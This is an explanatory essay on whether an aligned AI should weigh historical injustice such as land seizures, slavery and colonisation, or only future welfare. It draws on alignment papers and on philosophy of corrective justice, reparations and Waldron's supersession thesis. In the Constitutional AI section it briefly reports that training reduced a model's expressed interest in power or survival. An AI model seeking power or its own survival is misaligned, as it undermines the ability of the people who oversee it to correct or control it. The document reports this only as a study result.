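# Should aligned AI weigh historical injustice or only future welfare?

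## What does it mean for an AI to count past injustice?

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, and an aligned AI is a system that does. Part of the work is deciding which values the system should have, and some of the candidates conflict. For example, a person who asks an AI what is best for humanity may want to know only how each option would affect people's lives from now on, or may also want the answer to reflect what states and peoples owe for slavery, conquest and the taking of land, even where the victims died long ago. Most of the ideas in this dispute come from philosophers and lawyers, who argued about those debts well before anyone thought of asking an AI.

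*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values in a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to encode. Engineering skill alone cannot settle the normative part. A system could do exactly what its designers intended and still divide a public budget in a way that half the country thinks is unjust.

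### Why "best" needs a standard

Gabriel lists six things an AI could align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests, and values. A system told to "do what is best for everyone" can understand the intention behind the instruction and still lack an answer, because the intention refers to a value the speaker has not spelled out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

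Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic tested the instruction in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, training language models on a principle they state roughly as "do what's best for humanity". One model wrote two answers to each of 97,706 questions, and another picked the better answer in each pair, guided by a principle drawn at random from a list of nine. A third model learned from those picks to score answers, and its scores served as the reward in training an assistant. Crowdworkers judged this assistant almost as harmless as one the team had trained on more specific principles, and it expressed less interest in power or survival.

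The vague principle worked for that purpose, but it left the matter of past wrongs open. One of the nine principles concerns which answer a person who cares only about human welfare would prefer. Most of the others are about threats to humanity or an AI that puts its own interests first, and none mentions redress. Kundu and colleagues call it a "potentially huge problem" that their approach leaves the interpretation of "good for humanity" to the AI. They expect that interpretation to be culture-bound and to vary by language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the system fills in the phrase from its training data, and so may lean towards the views most common there, in a way that is hard to detect before release. The phrase has nevertheless been reused in robotics, where *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) includes "Do what is best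 for humanity" as a complete one-rule constitution, for comparison with longer ones.

The wider research literature does not supply the missing standard either. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely heavily on people's preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check for a definition only after a first pass, because so few of the papers had one.

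Anthropic's current approach is more explicit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It lists fourteen considerations, "in no particular order", for a model to weigh when a request could do harm. They include individual wellbeing, the rule of law, the equal and fair treatment of individuals, and the protection of vulnerable groups. Redress for past wrongs is not listed separately. A model could reasonably treat a claim about stolen land as a matter of fairness or law, or could decide that nothing on the list covers it.

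### Welfare and two kinds of justice

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes. Some philosophers hold that it consists only of pleasant experience, or only of getting what one wants. According to Gabriel, the most common accounts are broader and include health, security, food, shelter, education, autonomy, relationships and a sense of self-worth. An AI that cared only about welfare would compare options by how well lives would go under each.

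Gabriel doubts that this is all there is to acting well. He points out that a society might prevent violence by scapegoating an innocent person, and that this could be wrong even if it served the collective interest. The scapegoat could complain of injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry takes its core definition from the Institutes of Justinian, a sixth-century codification of Roman law, which defines justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". People can be due something on quite different grounds, two of which have been distinguished since at least Aristotle.

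Distributive justice concerns how benefits and burdens should be shared. It involves someone with goods to hand out and several people with claims to them. In Aristotle's example, there are more would-be players than flutes, and the flutes should go to those who play best. Modern writers apply it to tax and property systems, and argue about whether equality, need or what people deserve should determine each person's share.

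Corrective justice concerns putting right a wrong done by one party to another. If Bill steals Alice's computer, he must give it back, even if Alice is richer than she deserves to be, because her claim does not depend on her having had a fair share in the first place. The authorities cannot settle the matter by giving her a computer that belongs to Charles, who is even more undeservedly rich, because the duty falls on the person who did the wrong. If Alice instead loses the computer in a boating accident, she may have an insurance claim, but she has no claim of corrective justice against anyone.

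Distributive and corrective justice can lead to different conclusions about land. Suppose a state once seized a people's territory, and the people later grew prosperous by other means. Distributive justice may give them no claim to more than they have, but their prosperity does not obviously settle whether they still have a claim under corrective justice.

### Historical injustice and reparations

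A historical injustice is a serious wrong whose direct victims and wrongdoers are mostly or all dead. In *A troubled inheritance*, Garner and Godman (2024) treat wrongs that groups commit against other groups as the standard cases. Their examples include chattel slavery in the United States, the Spanish colonisation of Latin America, and the Nordic states' forced displacement of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. They therefore set aside the trial of Captain Dreyfus, a French officer wrongly convicted of treason in the 1890s. They add that debates about historical injustice concern groups with some connection to the living, which is why hardly anyone argues over what happened to the Hittites.

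The Sámi case also shows the boundary between past and present injustice. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, researchers conducted humiliating "racial hygiene" studies on Sámi people. Today, mining companies exploit land where Sámi herders keep reindeer. A Sámi person may be angry about both, but the studies were done to their ancestors, while the mining wrongs people now alive.

Reparations are measures that repair a wrong. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), a paper on the labour behind AI datasets, notes that people typically associate the word with compensation for wartime abuses, colonisation or slavery, but that in practice reparations also involve recognition and direct support. Restitution is a form of reparation that returns the very thing someone took, such as a house or land. Compensation is a payment or other benefit that makes up for a loss. An apology or a reform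 can also be a reparation.

Claims for repair of past wrongs are common. *Reparations for the Future* (Wenar 2006) opens with a partial list of claimants: survivors of the Holocaust, families of people who disappeared in Argentina, African Americans, former colonies, Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia, and owners whose property communist governments took. Some of these claimants suffered the wrong themselves. In the harder cases, which make historical injustice a separate subject, the people asking for repair were born after the people who suffered.

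### Forward-looking and backward-looking reasons

Suppose a state pays compensation for land it took. Two officials can approve the payment for different reasons. One expects it to ease a long hostility and so improve life for everybody in the country. The other thinks the state should pay because it took the land, whether or not relations improve.

The first official's reason is forward-looking because it rests on making things better from now on, while the second's is backward-looking because it rests on the past wrong itself. Wenar draws this distinction at the most fundamental level of justification, beneath the reasons people give in a speech or a preamble. On a backward-looking theory, there is reason at that level "to make the present match the past", and defenders of such theories often speak of restoring a moral balance. On a forward-looking theory, the only reasons at that level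 are to improve the world from now on.

Wenar explains that even a forward-looking adviser cannot ignore history, because the past is evidence about the present, and cites the adage "to find a cure it helps to know what bit you". Survivors of a desert crash will take into account that their captain broke a leg, since this affects how they can get out. Negotiators trying to make peace between two peoples need to know that the two have loathed each other for decades.

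The same goes for an AI that plans public services. People in a district might avoid state clinics because their families have distrusted officials since the state took their land. A system with no record of the seizure might predict large benefits from a new clinic and be badly wrong. A forward-looking system therefore has good reason to learn the history, perhaps in as much detail as a backward-looking one.

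Forward-looking and backward-looking advisers differ over whether the past is a reason in itself. Suppose an adviser knows everything about present conditions and everything that each option would lead to. A forward-looking adviser would no longer need the history, since its only use was to help with the forecast, but a backward-looking adviser would still weigh it in the decision. Garner and Godman quote the philosopher Susan Stark, who holds that the obligation to repair "is rooted in the occurrence of the past injustice" and not solely in the shape of present institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* entry, past wrongs may matter because past people were victims of them, as well as through their effects on present and future people.

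A forward-looking thinker can support reparations. Wenar suspects that backward-looking reasons add almost nothing to the case for reparations, but he supports some reparations because they can build trust. A forward-looking thinker can also care about distribution as well as total welfare. Wenar counts a fairer distribution of rights and resources among the improvements worth making, so an adviser who wants a more equal distribution in the future is as forward-looking as one who wants the most total welfare.

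### One fund, two uses

In a hypothetical case, a government asks an AI which of two uses would be best for a fund that it cannot divide. A health programme would yield 120 units of welfare. A payment to a people whose land the state took in 1850 would yield 100. Everyone who carried out the seizure or lost land in it is dead. The payment would be compensation for the land, not a return of it.

Both figures include all future effects. The 100 already includes what the money would do for its recipients, what official recognition would mean to them, and any trust in government that would follow. Suppose also that the people each option would help are about equally well off today, so that distributive justice favours neither. Any remaining reason to favour the payment must then come from the events of 1850.

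The units are only meant to show how an adviser's principles turn a forecast into a recommendation. No real forecast would be so neat, since no one can measure welfare this finely, and theorists disagree about what to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice describes several rival measures, including satisfied preferences, basic needs met, and resources such as income. Counting resources might put the cash payment ahead, while counting basic needs might widen the health programme's lead.

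On the *future-only* position, only welfare from now on matters. The AI recommends the health programme because 120 is more than 100. It may have studied the seizure closely to arrive at the figure of 100, but it gives the seizure no further weight.

On the *weighing* position, the AI gives the claim a weight, *w*, and adds it to the payment's score. The payment then scores 100 + *w*, and the AI recommends it if that total is more than 120, so *w* must be greater than 20. The weight is how much future welfare the AI would give up to honour the claim, not an improvement in anyone's life. If *w* is zero, the AI makes the same recommendations as the future-only adviser.

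On the *constraint* position, the state should first pay what it owes, and may then compare welfare totals only among the remaining options. Gabriel describes rights in similar terms, as claims that "resist aggregation" and so are not simply added to the sum. The adviser might still set aside the claim against the state in an emergency, for instance if only the health programme could stop an epidemic.

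If the constraint adviser's limit were just a number, so that it set the claim aside whenever honouring it would lose more than 200 units, it would choose between these two options exactly as a weighing adviser with *w* at 200 would, except in a tie. A limit that depends on the kind of need at stake leads to different choices, as some variations on the case show.

| The options | Future-only | Weighing, with *w* = 30 | Constraint, except in an emergency |
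|---|---|---|---|
| Health 120, payment 100 | Health | Payment (130 to 120) | Payment |
| Health 140, payment 100 | Health | Health (140 to 130) | Payment |
| Health 140, by stopping an epidemic; payment 100 | Health | Health (140 to 130) | Health |
| Health 90, payment 100 | Payment | Payment (130 to 90) | Payment |

When the health programme yields only 90, all three advisers recommend the payment, so a government that saw only the recommendation could not tell which adviser it had consulted. The epidemic does not change the figure of 140, so the future-only and weighing advisers have no reason to change their answer, but the constraint adviser switches from the payment to the health programme.

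## What is owed for past wrongs, and who owes it?

The weighing adviser and the constraint adviser both assume that the state still owes a debt from 1850. To defend this assumption, they need to explain how a wrong creates a debt and how that debt extends to people who were not alive at the time.

### Aristotle's divided line

The classic account of corrective justice is in Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, which compares two parties to two lines of equal length. Suppose each line is 10 units long, and someone cuts 3 units from the first and adds them to the second. The lines now measure 7 and 13. The difference is 6, twice the amount moved, because one party lost the same 3 units that the other gained. A judge finds the midpoint, 10, and returns the longer line's extra 3 units to the shorter one.

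The equal lines stand for what each party had before the transaction, whether or not they were equally rich, and justice consists in each having as much afterwards as before. The parties' characters make no difference either. If a good man defrauds a bad man, the bad man can recover as much as a good man could, because "the law looks only to the distinctive character of the injury".

The model fits the theft of money best. Aristotle concedes that "gain" is a strained word for what an attacker gets from wounding someone. The model can fit land just as poorly. If the people lost burial grounds and a way of life in 1850, while the state gained some mediocre pasture, taking back the state's gain would not make up for the people's loss. The model also doesn't explain why the land was theirs, or what should happen if both parties die before a judge acts.

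### Nozick's three principles

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), tried to explain rightful ownership entirely through history. His principle of acquisition covers how people may come to own unowned things, and his principle of transfer covers how owners may pass on their holdings, such as by sale or gift. If every step followed these two principles, the resulting distribution is just, however unequal. A third principle, rectification, applies when someone has violated either of the others.

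Rectifying an injustice means identifying it and its consequences, then estimating what people would have held without it, and finally moving actual holdings towards that estimate. In the land case, this requires finding out whether the people acquired the land justly, whether they ever validly gave it up, and who would probably hold it today if the state had left it alone.

Nozick called the issues involved in rectifying past injustices very complex and left them to a full treatment that he did not supply. He suggested a rule of thumb for societies with little historical information. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the poorest group is the likeliest to include victims of the worst injustices or their descendants, then a society might approximate rectification by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. He added that this rule may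 well be implausible, and that each society needs one suited to its own history.

The admission weakens the argument Nozick is best known for, that justice does not call for a state that redistributes wealth. He accepted that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfers unless it is clear that the need to rectify past injustice could not justify the scheme. That would be hard to show in a country built partly on seized land. He also allowed that past injustices might be great enough to require a more extensive state for a while.

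Both accounts also have difficulty with wrongs that broke no rule then in force, because they treat a wrong as a departure from acceptable rules. Von Platz and Reidy point out in *The Structural Diversity of Historical Injustices* (2006) that many historical wrongs were of this kind. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it violated an entitlement that Kuwait had under international rules. Slaveholders in 1810, by contrast, denied enslaved people nothing that American law entitled them to. The injustice lay in a system that left enslaved people out. Similarly, the international order of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries permitted conquest.

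Von Platz and Reidy argue that backward-looking and forward-looking considerations both bear on every claim to repair, but in different proportions. The minimum weight of backward-looking considerations is highest when someone violated an entitlement and lower when the rules themselves were unjust. On this view, the weight *w* in the land case should depend partly on whether the seizure broke a treaty or followed a law that let the state take land, though they offer no formula for setting it. A more thoroughly unjust order could therefore leave its victims with a weaker backward-looking claim, which may seem perverse. One possible reply is that under such an order there is no just starting point to return to, so more of the repair has to consist of building something new.

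### A state that outlives its citizens

Butt's *Contemporary Rights and Duties of Apology for Historic Injustice* (2024) recounts the central difficulty with reparation for old wrongs, which the philosopher Janna Thompson called the "exclusion principle". Under this principle, only those who suffered an injustice are entitled to reparation, and only those who committed it should have to make it. If everyone involved in an injustice committed in 1850 is dead, nobody seems to be left to make or receive reparation.

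One response is that the wrongdoer was a state, and the state still exists. States are legal persons that outlast their members, and they remain bound by treaties that earlier governments signed. Meyer (2006) argues that a state can owe repair for crimes that its past members committed in its name. War reparations already work this way, since taxpayers may go on funding them long after the generation that fought has died.

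Legal continuity is only a convention, though, and a citizen might ask why she should accept it. Thompson's answer begins with interests that reach beyond a person's lifetime. Parents care what becomes of their children, scholars hope that later readers will value their work, and most people want a fair reputation after they die. Because these interests do so much to make a life meaningful, people may reasonably demand some things of their successors, such as carrying out a will or not spreading malicious lies about the dead. Anyone who makes these demands must accept similar ones from her predecessors.

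Thompson extends the argument to relations between communities. Peoples whose members have such interests should treat one another as lasting communities, which includes keeping long-term agreements. Each generation therefore inherits its predecessors' promises, along with a duty to make amends for the ones they broke. If the state signed a treaty in 1842 that reserved the land for the people, its present citizens have inherited a broken promise. If there was no treaty, Thompson can still appeal to a general duty of respect between communities, but it is harder to say what that duty required in 1850.

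Garner and Godman object that a community's history can differ from that of its state. The United States did not exist in 1621, so a theory of state liability leaves out whatever colonists did to enslaved and Indigenous people before independence. The Sámi had no state. Thompson's theory applies better to these cases than a purely legal one because it also covers tribes, ethnic groups and families. Other philosophers hold the nation responsible instead of the state, but a nation has no treasury, and its membership is harder to define.

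Reparations funded by taxes would also fall on recent immigrants. *Reparations* (Ballivian, Blog of the APA, 2023) quotes the economist Walter E. Williams, who asked whether the millions who immigrated to the United States in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries should have to pay for slavery. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider replies by separating personal liability from civic responsibility. A newcomer is not at fault, but she contributes because members of a political community share its necessary expenses, much as a new club member's fee may go partly towards an old debt. She will also help to pay interest on bonds that the government issued before she came. This is a good answer to the complaint that reparations blame the innocent, but it does not show that the state has a debt, and it fits people who chose to join better than people who were born there.

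### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who did nothing wrong can owe something to the victims of a wrong merely because they benefited from it, even involuntarily. Butt defends a version of this principle in *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable* (2014) with an example. A woman leaves £1,000 and a note asking a gardener to clip her hedge into a peacock. An enemy swaps the note for another, and the gardener clips her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour is delighted, because he had wanted the same peacock at the same price but had forgotten to post his letter ordering it. Butt thinks the neighbour should give the woman £1,000, because he cannot consistently condemn the trick and keep what it brought him. Audiences disagree sharply about the case.

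The paper's title comes from David Hume, who went to court when a contractor billed him for house repairs he had not ordered. Hume argued that if such benefits created debts, tradesmen could mend any house in Edinburgh and send the owner a bill. Butt agrees that the law should not allow this. But Hume's contractor chose to do the work, whereas the woman lost her money through someone else's wrongdoing, and returning it would leave her neighbour no worse off than if nobody had touched the note. For readers who are still not persuaded, Butt offers the weaker principle that a beneficiary who keeps the gain can deserve blame, whether or not anyone may force him to pay.

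In *Benefiting from the Wrong-doing of Others*, Goodin and Barry work out how much a beneficiary owes. They imagine a man of 50 who discovers that his late father bribed an official to get him into Harvard. The applicant he displaced became a mechanic, was in and out of jail and led an unhappy life. The man cannot return an education, so he owes the other applicant the cash value of what he himself gained from it, and no more. If Harvard did little for the man while missing out ruined the other applicant, public funds might make up the difference. If the man is only 30% confident that the bribe took place, and the education was worth $100,000 to him, he might pay $30,000. He may also owe less if paying would disrupt his life so badly that he lost more than he had gained.

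Suppose a fire destroys the waiting list, so that the displaced applicant could be any of 1,000 people. Goodin and Barry think the man must give up the benefit anyway. Butt's principle does not require this unless giving it up would help repair the effects of the wrong. The disagreement matters most in the worst cases, such as when an empire wipes out a whole people. There may then be no heirs to compensate, and only Goodin and Barry's view would clearly require those who profited to give up their gains.

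Even if beneficiaries have a moral duty to pay, that duty alone does not entitle a government to tax them. Ballivian compares the case of a burglar who leaves a family without food for the week. The neighbours may have a duty to help, but the government cannot use that duty to justify charging them. He suggests instead that a state may tax citizens for the benefits it provides, and may charge more to groups it has favoured. He counts white immigrants and newborns among the favoured in the United States, because they have better access to opportunities that the state long kept from Black Americans. An immigrant who arrived last year could fairly object that she has had those advantages for only a year.

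Goodin, in *Disgorging the fruits of historical wrongdoing* (2013), recommends giving up gains from past wrongs, partly because this takes less information than other responses. Where even that information is missing, he thinks general redistributive taxation might be close enough. This resembles Nozick's rule of thumb and has a similar drawback, since an adviser who cared only about distributive justice could support the same tax without considering the past.

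### Refusal as a new wrong

A different strategy is to hold living people responsible for something they are doing themselves. In an example from Butt's *Nations, Overlapping Generations and Historic Injustice* (2006), the rulers of one nation take a work of art from another and hide it. Two hundred years later someone finds it, and the government refuses to give it back. Living people are responsible for that refusal, even though none of them committed the theft. Their nation now owes an apology, and perhaps compensation for the tourists the work would have attracted.

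People who come of age later can then share responsibility for the refusal. A year later, perhaps 95% of the nation's adults are the same people, and 5% have just turned 18. Butt grants that if a plague had killed everyone else, it might be unfair to hold the refusal against these new adults. But real generations overlap, so the new adults join a group that already has a debt, and if they vote against paying it, they do wrong too. By the fiftieth anniversary, a nation that has refused every year has committed 51 injustices, even if all the first voters are dead. Citizens who voted to pay are not to blame, but they should keep pressing for a just settlement.

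A debtor also cannot escape a debt by waiting. Butt, in *Inheriting rights to reparation* (2013), imagines a wrongdoer who has refused for ten years to compensate a gambler. If paid, the gambler would almost certainly have lost the money by now, but this does not excuse the wrongdoer, because he is still refusing to pay.

The argument is weakest at its first step. Keeping something is unjust only if someone else has a right to it, and Butt acknowledges that a separate argument is needed to show that the robbed nation's present members inherited that right. A critic who thinks the claim to the land lapsed in 1900 will see no wrong in rejecting a petition in 1950. But if the claim still holds, the officials who rejected the latest petition cannot defend themselves by pointing out that they were born long after 1850.

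### What each form of repair can do

Restitution returns what was taken. It avoids most guesswork about what would have happened without the wrong, but it works only if the thing still exists, and it cannot remedy murder or torture. Compensation requires comparing how the claimants are doing with how they would have done without the wrong, which becomes harder as decades pass.

Von Platz and Reidy argue that money alone never satisfies a claim to reparation, because paying someone doesn't admit fault. An insurer also pays people who lose their homes in a hurricane. A state that pays for a seizure without admitting fault treats it as bad luck, which can be insulting. An apology addresses the damaged relationship. They add that repairing it takes both sides, so the victims should be willing to attempt forgiveness or at least reconciliation. This seems a lot to ask of people who may simply want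 their land back.

An apology also has to come from the right party and be made to the right party. An innocent beneficiary can hand over a gain but has nothing to apologise for. A state that has existed since 1850 can apologise for the seizure, and later generations can apologise for having failed to apologise. To show why the recipient matters, Butt imagines the owner of a damaged car who transfers her rights to a neighbour. The culprit could pay the neighbour, but it is unclear what apologising to the neighbour would mean.

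Sometimes the living can only acknowledge what happened. Terrance Lavin learned that his great-great-grandfather, a New York policeman, had beaten a janitor named Casper Pfost to death in 1889 and never stood trial. In 2014 he tracked down one of Pfost's descendants, who had not known about the killing, and the two men visited the scene together.

Reform means changing unjust rules. If a law barred a people from voting or owning land, paying them while keeping the law would leave the injustice in place. But changing the law does not return what the state took while the law was in force. In the land case, reform might mean a law that forbids further development of the land without the people's consent.

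### Five parts of a claim

Any claim about the land has to identify a wrong, a claimant, a party that owes, a loss and a remedy. Suppose an AI searches the state's archives for all five. The table adds hypothetical findings to the case.

| Part of the claim | What records could establish | What still takes a moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong | A treaty of 1842 reserved the land to the people, and soldiers cleared it in 1850 | Whether the seizure would have been unjust without the treaty |
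| The claimant | Who lived there, who their descendants are, and whether their community still exists | Whether descent or membership passes on a claim |
| The party that owes | Which government gave the order, what replaced it, and who owns the land now | Whether the state, the owners or neither must answer for it |
| The loss | The area, its uses, later sale prices and the people's incomes since | Which losses count, and what to compare them with |
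| The remedy | Whether return is possible, what it would cost and what the people want | Which form of repair is fitting, and how much is enough |

The historical questions also require judgement. If officials recorded the clearance as a "cession", a system trained on their paperwork might conclude that the families gave up the land voluntarily. Any surviving letters from the families might describe soldiers burning their houses. The AI can compare the two kinds of evidence as a historian would. But even if it learns exactly what the soldiers did, it still needs a standard for what makes a transfer valid.

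People could agree on the history and still disagree about who should pay. Suppose the present owners of the land are $60 million better off because of the seizure, and the people are $90 million worse off. If the state is the same party that broke the treaty, it owes $90 million. On Goodin and Barry's view, the owners owe $60 million, and the public might cover the other $30 million. If the state also rejected valid petitions in 1921 and 1964, it could owe more under Butt's argument about refusal. Another document might change the figures, but it could not show which theory is correct.

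Facts alone cannot settle the remedy either. Even if a land survey showed that 40,000 people now live on the site, most of them in houses they bought in good faith, it would not determine whether the descendants of the families who were there in 1850 are still entitled to get the land back.

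## Do old claims fade as time passes and circumstances change?

Returning the land could mean moving the 40,000 people who now live on it. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, argues that such changes can alter what justice requires, as well as make restitution awkward. A situation that began as an injustice can therefore, in his view, stop being one.

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, first published this "supersession thesis" in 1992 with his home country, New Zealand, in mind. In the nineteenth century the British Crown acquired most of the South Island, about 34 million acres, from the Ngāi Tahu, a Māori people. It paid just over £14,750 and left them 35,000 acres. Waldron's ancestors were among the settlers who followed.

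### The two waterholes

Waldron imagines two groups on a large plain, F and G, each with its own waterhole. Water is plentiful, so G may reasonably tell F to keep away. Then a drought dries up every waterhole in the area except G's. G must now share, even though it acquired the waterhole fairly, because the members of F have nowhere else to drink. What owners may do with their property therefore depends partly on other people's circumstances.

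Now suppose that before the drought, F's members forced their way to G's waterhole out of greed and drank there, while refusing to share their own. This was unjust, and they should have left. But once the drought comes, they need G's water as much as innocent neighbours would, and G has the same duty to share it. F's members carry on as before, but their use of the waterhole is no longer unjust. Waldron thinks anyone who denies that this is possible must also deny that circumstances ever affect who may keep what.

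The thesis is harder to accept when the wrong itself creates the need. If F's members had stayed at home, they might have been able to walk to other waterholes in the west, but the journey from G's waterhole is too long. An opponent might say that they brought this on themselves. Waldron replies that their infant children, who have done nothing wrong, would die on the way. The changes that supersede an injustice can therefore include facts that the injustice created.

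New Zealand's population is about twenty times what it was in 1840, and Britain would not take back the settlers' descendants. Farming and technology have also changed what the land can produce. Waldron concludes that justice there cannot now require anything like the distribution of 1840.

The thesis depends on changes in circumstances rather than the passage of time itself. A drought can supersede a claim within a year, while a claim can survive for centuries, or grow stronger, if circumstances change in other ways. The thesis therefore doesn't support an algorithm that shrinks every old claim by a fixed percentage per year. When Waldron applied his thesis to Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967, he found it important that the settlers, unlike those in New Zealand, lived within a day's walk of a state that would take them back.

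Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, accepts that unjust holdings can become just in limited circumstances, but doubts that the colonisation of Australia clearly meets the conditions. In the land case too, somebody would have to show that the residents have nowhere else to go. This difficulty would not arise if the site were empty pasture.

### When a thing drops out of its owner's life

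Waldron's other argument is about attachment. People build their lives around the things they use, and many theories of property treat this as part of the reason to protect ownership. A family that lost its farm decades ago must have found another way to live, and its plans and efforts now centre on that, while the people on the farm have come to depend on it. Waldron thinks the family's claim weakens as the occupiers' claim grows, even if the family still longs for the farm or campaigns for its return.

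He admits that this may seem harsh, because it seems to hold the family's success in rebuilding its life against them. He replies that nobody should pretend a thing still plays a part in someone's life when it does not.

The argument applies better to farms than to sacred places. *Against Supersession* (Sanderson 2011) quotes an exception Waldron made in 1992, that a people's claim that the land they lost is still sacred and central to their way of life may be as credible a hundred years later as it was at the time of the loss. Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, adds that many Indigenous peoples understand owning land as a relationship of mutual care, in which people and land have duties to each other. Dividing a place into private plots does not obviously end such a relationship. In the land case, the claim to the burial grounds could therefore outlast the claim to the pasture.

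### How much supersession takes away

The spirit of Waldron's thesis is that people who find themselves side by side should share what is there as if they were a new community, even if some of them are there because of a wrong. He allows that justice may refer to the past, but thinks its "primary focus is on the present".

The philosophers Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore separate Waldron's attitude to justice from the thesis, which is only that changed circumstances can end an injustice. Someone whose reasons are mainly backward-looking can accept the thesis and still think that old claims give way only to urgent need. The constraint adviser does something similar when it sets aside the state's debt to stop an epidemic. Waldron's attitude would favour present needs in far more cases.

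Meyer and Waligore also point out that supersession need not be total or permanent. It would be partial if F could drink at G's waterhole during the drought, but only on terms that reflect how F got there, such as doing most of the maintenance. Supersession can also be dormant, so that F must leave if a new waterhole appears. It may become final if everyone grows so attached to the place over generations that moving anybody would be wrong. The philosopher Julio Montero similarly argues that F's thirst may entitle it to use the water but not to own the waterhole.

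In a 2022 reply to critics, Waldron accepted that supersession is a matter of degree, but resisted the idea that F must always have lesser rights than G because of the original wrong. He seems right about F's descendants born at the waterhole, who would otherwise have lower standing all their lives for something their ancestors did.

### Does the thesis reward holding on?

If an injustice can end because people have settled on stolen land, a government has a reason to settle people there quickly and wait. Waldron calls this a moral hazard, an arrangement that encourages people to behave badly by protecting them from the consequences.

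He replies that his thesis doesn't permit anyone to commit or prolong an injustice. While a seizure is still unjust, everyone has a duty to stop it and undo it. The prospect of supersession makes this more urgent, since it may deepen the victims' despair. He also doesn't think a later generation should ignore the thesis to deter others. That would deny living people what justice now requires for them, which he compares to hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

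The comparison shows why the thesis could be true even if it has bad effects, but it doesn't remove those effects. Meyer and Waligore suggest judging a public conception of justice partly by the behaviour it encourages. This would matter for an AI that advised many governments. If the AI were known to apply the thesis, a government planning to take land could ask it how many houses to build before justice no longer required returning the land.

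The incentive is weaker if a state that keeps the land still has to pay for taking it. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances may rule out restitution without ruling out other kinds of repair. If the waterhole can barely support both groups, F cannot give up its share, but it can still apologise. When resources are less scarce, it can pay into a fund for G. Harrison suggests helping Māori groups buy property in their original territory whenever an owner puts it up for sale. A government could also apologise and reform its institutions now, then transfer land later, when doing so would no longer leave anyone destitute.

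Harrison finds that Waldron's 1992 article conflated restitution and reparation, because Waldron introduced reparation as his topic but concluded by giving present claims priority over it. The criticism fits Waldron's 2004 article less well, since he calls compensation a separate question there. Harrison also requires that the wrong left the claimant worse off, whereas *Supersession-Proof Reparations* (Lambrecht, 2025) bases the claim on the wrong itself.

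In his 2022 reply, Waldron went further and accepted that, even after supersession, the wrongdoer still owes compensation for the original wrong and for each further period of unjustly keeping the thing, plus interest on any unpaid compensation. If the city's growth superseded the claim to the land in 1950, say, the state would still owe something for the seizure, for a century of withholding the land, and for its delay in paying. This brings Waldron close to Butt's view that every refusal is a new wrong.

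It also limits how far the thesis applies to the choice between the health programme and the payment, because the payment was compensation. An adviser who accepts supersession could rule out moving the residents and still give the claim some weight.

### Who decides which changes matter?

Deciding which changes supersede a claim requires a theory of justice. Gordon Christie, an Inuvialuit scholar, argues that in British Columbia this theory comes from the settlers' side, so talk of supersession pushes aside Indigenous law and morality along with Indigenous claims. A court might treat a new town as an important change while giving no weight to a people's continuing duties to the valley where it was built. Christie concludes that nobody should use the language of supersession in Canada.

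The philosopher Esme Murdock questions whether the injustice is over. She argues that many institutions in the United States grew out of ones that existed to oppress Indigenous and Black people, and that they still serve these groups badly. Sanderson similarly argues that Indigenous peoples in Canada face wrongs today as well as the effects of old ones.

Waldron replied that Murdock's evidence bears on whether supersession has occurred, not on whether it can. That is a fair defence of the claim that supersession is possible, but it does not answer Christie's complaint about who gets to judge the evidence. Waldron did concede that his account of the ties between people and land was thin, and that Indigenous understandings should supplement it.

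### What would the claimants have had?

If compensation is still owed, its size depends on how the claimants would have fared without the wrong. If they would now have $150 million but actually have $60 million, their loss is $90 million.

The $150 million is the difficult figure. *Indigenous Minorities and the Shadow of Injustice Past* quotes Waldron's objection that asking what the owners would have done with their land is asking "how people would have exercised their freedom". They might have farmed it well, sold it cheaply or gambled it away. One possible remedy, described in the notes for Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2021* (2021), is to assume that everyone would have made economically rational choices. But a sensible choice I never made lacks the authority of one I did make because, as Waldron puts it, it is "the act of choosing that has authority".

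In *How Far Back Should We Go?*, the economist Cowen (2002) raises a further problem, which is what to imagine happening instead of the wrong. If settlers had not stolen land in North America, they might have traded peacefully, stayed in Europe or stolen something else. He thinks no investigation can show which of these alternatives to use. One can ask what would have followed if the settlers had traded, but only after stipulating that they did.

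The result can depend on what we assume would have happened without the injustice. Opponents of reparations for American slavery sometimes compare the descendants of enslaved people with people in Africa today and find no loss, while supporters tend to compare them with the descendants of imagined free migrants and find a large one. After the Second World War, Norway awarded the sole survivor of a Jewish family of eight only one-seventh of the property of the head of the family. Officials reasoned that the survivor would have had to share the inheritance if the others had not been murdered. An ordinary legal approach would have given the survivor all of it.

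Cowen considers choosing the comparison on moral grounds, by asking how the claimants would have fared if the wrongdoers had done the right thing. For slavery, this might mean supposing that slaveholders freed each person on arrival or that they never bought anyone, and the two would lead to different sums. Still, the moral approach avoids some perverse results, such as Norway reducing an award on the ground that the other heirs were murdered.

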